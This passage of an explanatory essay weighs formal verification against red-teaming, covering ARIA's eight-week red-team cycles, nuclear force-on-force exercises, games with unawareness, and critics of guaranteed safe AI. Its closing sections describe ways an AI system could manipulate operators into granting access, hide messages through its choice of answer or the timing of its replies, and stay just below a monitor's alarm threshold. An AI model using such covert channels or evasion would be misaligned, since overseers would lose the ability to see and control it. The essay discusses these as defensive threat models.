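With *f* at 35%, *c* at 50% and *s* at 40%, losses fall by about 10%. The values for *c* and *s* are guesses, and *s* is hard to estimate for the same reason that attack probabilities are. Even so, ARIA's trillion pounds isn't absurd. ARIA mentions a naive projection that puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at £10 trillion a year, and 10% of that is £1 trillion. The £10 trillion figure is probably the least reliable number in the calculation.

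In another respect, the exclusions make proof look less useful than it is. A proof can still limit where an intruder with a stolen password goes next, as it did on the helicopter. Two of ARIA's example targets assume that the attacker is already inside. One is a system for managing access to a private network, which has to stop a compromised computer from reaching others it isn't authorised to reach. The other is an environment for AI agents in which every agent may have been taken over, and each can use only the tools and files that somebody has explicitly granted it. Neither prevents the initial deception, but both would limit the resulting damage.

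### Testing verified systems every eight weeks

ARIA acknowledges in its call that a specification may be incomplete, that an attacker model may omit real routes of attack, and that the trusted computing base may rest on assumptions that fail in use. To avoid relying on the proofs alone, it set aside £2–3 million of the £20 million budget for a single red team, which must be independent of the teams that build the systems.

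Each cycle lasts eight weeks. In the first six, a team builds a component and proves it secure while the red team watches. The red team attacks in the seventh week and reports everything it tried, with enough detail for others to reproduce any successful attack. In the eighth week, the builders study the report and agree on their next target with ARIA. The teams move to harder targets as AI gets better at proof, which is sensible, but any one version may face only a few rounds of attack.

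ARIA scheduled the first projects to start on 1 September 2026 and the programme to end in November 2027. On that schedule, the first cycle would have finished in late October 2026. ARIA planned for three to six building teams, and by October it was funding eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. In November, ARIA was still inviting proposals and its programme page gave no red-team results, so there is no public evidence yet on how well these systems withstand attack.

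When results come, the successful attacks will probably be more informative than the failed ones. If most of the successful attacks exploit flaws in the specification or in nearby unverified code, that would match what Fonseca and colleagues found. A successful attack on a property the team had proved would be more worrying, because it would suggest a fault in the proof checker or in the model of the machine.

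### Why surviving a red team gives no failure rate

A record of surviving red-team attacks can predict a failure rate only if later conditions resemble past ones, as with a plant's operating records. If eight systems each survived seven cycles, the red team would have failed 56 times in a row. For a machine that fails by chance, 56 successes would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. That estimate would be unreliable here because the same people attack each time, perhaps with the same blind spots, and later attackers will choose their own methods and take as long as they like.

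Time alone makes a large difference. Take a flaw that a skilled searcher would need ten weeks on average to find, with the same chance of finding it in any week:

| Time spent searching | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 week, the red team's attack | 10% |
| 7 weeks, if watching the system being built counts in full | 50% |
| 1 year | 99% |

If the operator thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of such a flaw, seven weeks without a discovery would lower that to 11%. This is useful evidence, but it depends on two guesses. The 11% is the chance that the flaw exists, not a failure rate, and if it does exist, whoever finds it can succeed every time. An estimate of how long a search takes can also go out of date as attackers get better tools. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two of OpenAI's models had beaten AISI's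 hardest cyber range.

American nuclear plants have faced staged attacks for much longer. The NRC runs force-on-force exercises at each plant at least once every three years. A mock attack team with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach and "destroy" equipment whose loss could release radiation, while a separate shift of guards protects the plant from real attacks. The plant knows the dates in advance, and the mock attackers are no stronger than the design basis threat allows.

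In the 1990s, these exercises exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested. This was useful because the plants could correct them, but good results were harder to interpret. In 2003 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) found that some plants had used more guards than on a normal day, that the attackers were sometimes untrained in terrorist tactics, and that some carried rubber guns. The NRC made the exercises more realistic, but in 2004 the industry's trade association hired Wackenhut, which also guarded about half of the plants, to supply the attackers. The following year, Congress told the NRC to deal with such conflicts of interest. ARIA avoids this problem by refusing to appoint one organisation to both roles.

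Even a perfect record in exercises would prove little about the probability of a successful attack. A plant that won two exercises every three years for 30 years would have 20 wins, which would put the attackers' chance of success below 14% with 95% confidence. That upper limit is far too high for a reactor. The calculation also assumes that real attackers would resemble the mock ones, which would be false for a group larger than the design basis threat.

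Both kinds of test show only that a particular team with stated access, tools and time didn't succeed. HACMS supports such a claim fairly well because it is clear what access and tools the red team had and for how long, so readers can judge how much better a real attacker might do.

### Moves that nobody has listed

Red teams are useful partly because they may think of a move that the defender hasn't. Ordinary game theory can't represent this directly, because its players know every possible move and can assign each a probability, even if they are unsure which one the opponent will choose. In a game with unawareness, a player doesn't know that some of the moves exist.

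Yossi Feinberg's *Games with Unawareness* represents such a situation as a collection of ordinary games. One describes what can really happen, another what the defender thinks can happen, another what the attacker thinks the defender thinks can happen, and so on. Each player chooses well in the game they believe they are playing, but the result can differ greatly from what any of them expected.

For the tank, the defender might choose between a network filter that costs £1 million and an overflow pipe that costs £3 million. A spill would cost £20 million. The filter stops attacks over the network but not an intruder who opens a manual inlet valve, while the pipe prevents a spill either way:

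| Defence | Total cost if the attacker uses the network (£ million) | Total cost if the attacker opens the manual valve (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Network filter | 1 | 21 |
| Overflow pipe | 3 | 3 |

A defender who doesn't know about the valve sees only the first column of costs, buys the filter and expects to lose £1 million. An attacker who knows about the valve, and knows that the defender doesn't, uses it. The defender then loses £21 million, even though buying the filter was the right choice given the costs they could see.

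This analysis is most useful to a third party who knows more than the players. Suppose a regulator discovers the valve before either side knows about it. If the regulator publishes the discovery and the operator fits the pipe in time, the operator's cost rises from £1 million to £3 million. If an attacker uses the valve before the pipe is fitted, the cost is £21 million. The regulator should tell the operator privately and wait until the pipe is fitted before publishing, unless it thinks attackers are about to discover the valve anyway.

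A defender can also suspect that there is an attack they haven't thought of. Some models represent this with an extra, unnamed move. If the unnamed attack has probability *q* and would cause a £20 million spill despite the filter, the filter's expected cost is £(1 + 20*q*) million, so the pipe is better when *q* is above 10%. But the defender has to guess *q* without being able to describe the attack. The calculation also assumes that the pipe would stop the attack, which no one can check.

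Adding unawareness to the model can't extend a worst-case guarantee to moves outside the list. No defence passes if an unlisted move can do anything at all, and any limit on what it can do has to be justified like any other assumption about the attacker. The pipe is attractive because its proof depends only on how much water the supply can deliver, so it covers many unlisted attacks.

### The critics of formal verification for AI safety

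The guaranteed safe AI proposal has drawn criticism that partly concerns attackers. Two of the best-known critics are Andrew Dickson, who wrote *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. They mainly object that proofs apply to models, and that nobody can model the messy parts of the world well enough for a proof to matter. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates shift their argument, pointing to closed, well-understood systems when they say proofs are feasible but to powerful general AI when they say proofs are needed.

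Advocates reply that a model has to be sound, meaning that it covers everything the real system might do, but doesn't have to be exact. A model that only limits a reactor's temperature to below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. They also deny promising complete safety. They recommend proofs for systems such as power grids and software, and agree that proofs don't suit chatbots, because nobody can write a formal specification for open-ended conversation.

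This seems a good answer for the tank, whose supply pipe limits what any attacker can do, but it works less well for deception. One critic asked how anyone could build the sound model of human psychology needed to prove that an AI system could not manipulate its operators. A model that allowed every possible response to persuasion would probably be sound, but it would also allow the operator to hand over access, so almost no system would pass. In practice, the advocates propose keeping such systems away from people and releasing only answers that a checker can verify.

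An AI system that can choose among several correct answers could hide a message in its choice. Advocates therefore suggest requiring a proof that only one answer meets the specification. The system can then either give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Like the WPA3 proof, this approach doesn't prevent leaks through timing unless somebody also controls when the system replies. A system that could choose any of 1,024 distinguishable moments to reply would convey about ten more bits each time.

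The two sides also disagree about monitoring. Advocates would monitor the system as it runs and switch to a cautious backup if what happens differs from the model's predictions. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That objection is unfair, because a guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can check some of them. But monitoring works better against accidental errors in a model than against attackers. An attacker who knows the alarm's threshold can stay just below it, and one who wants a shutdown can trigger the alarm on purpose.

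Critics also argue that a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that a particular machine was built that way, or that nobody has tampered with it since. Advocates propose cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but they require trusting whoever makes the hardware, and compromised suppliers are one of the attack routes that ARIA excludes.

Hatfield-Dodds has called guaranteed safe AI vaporware and asked for a demonstration. HACMS is a partial answer because it showed that proofs about software can help protect a real vehicle from skilled attackers. ARIA's projects may show whether AI can reduce the work of producing such proofs enough to make them practical for widely used software. Neither HACMS nor ARIA's projects involve a world model of a physical plant with people in it.
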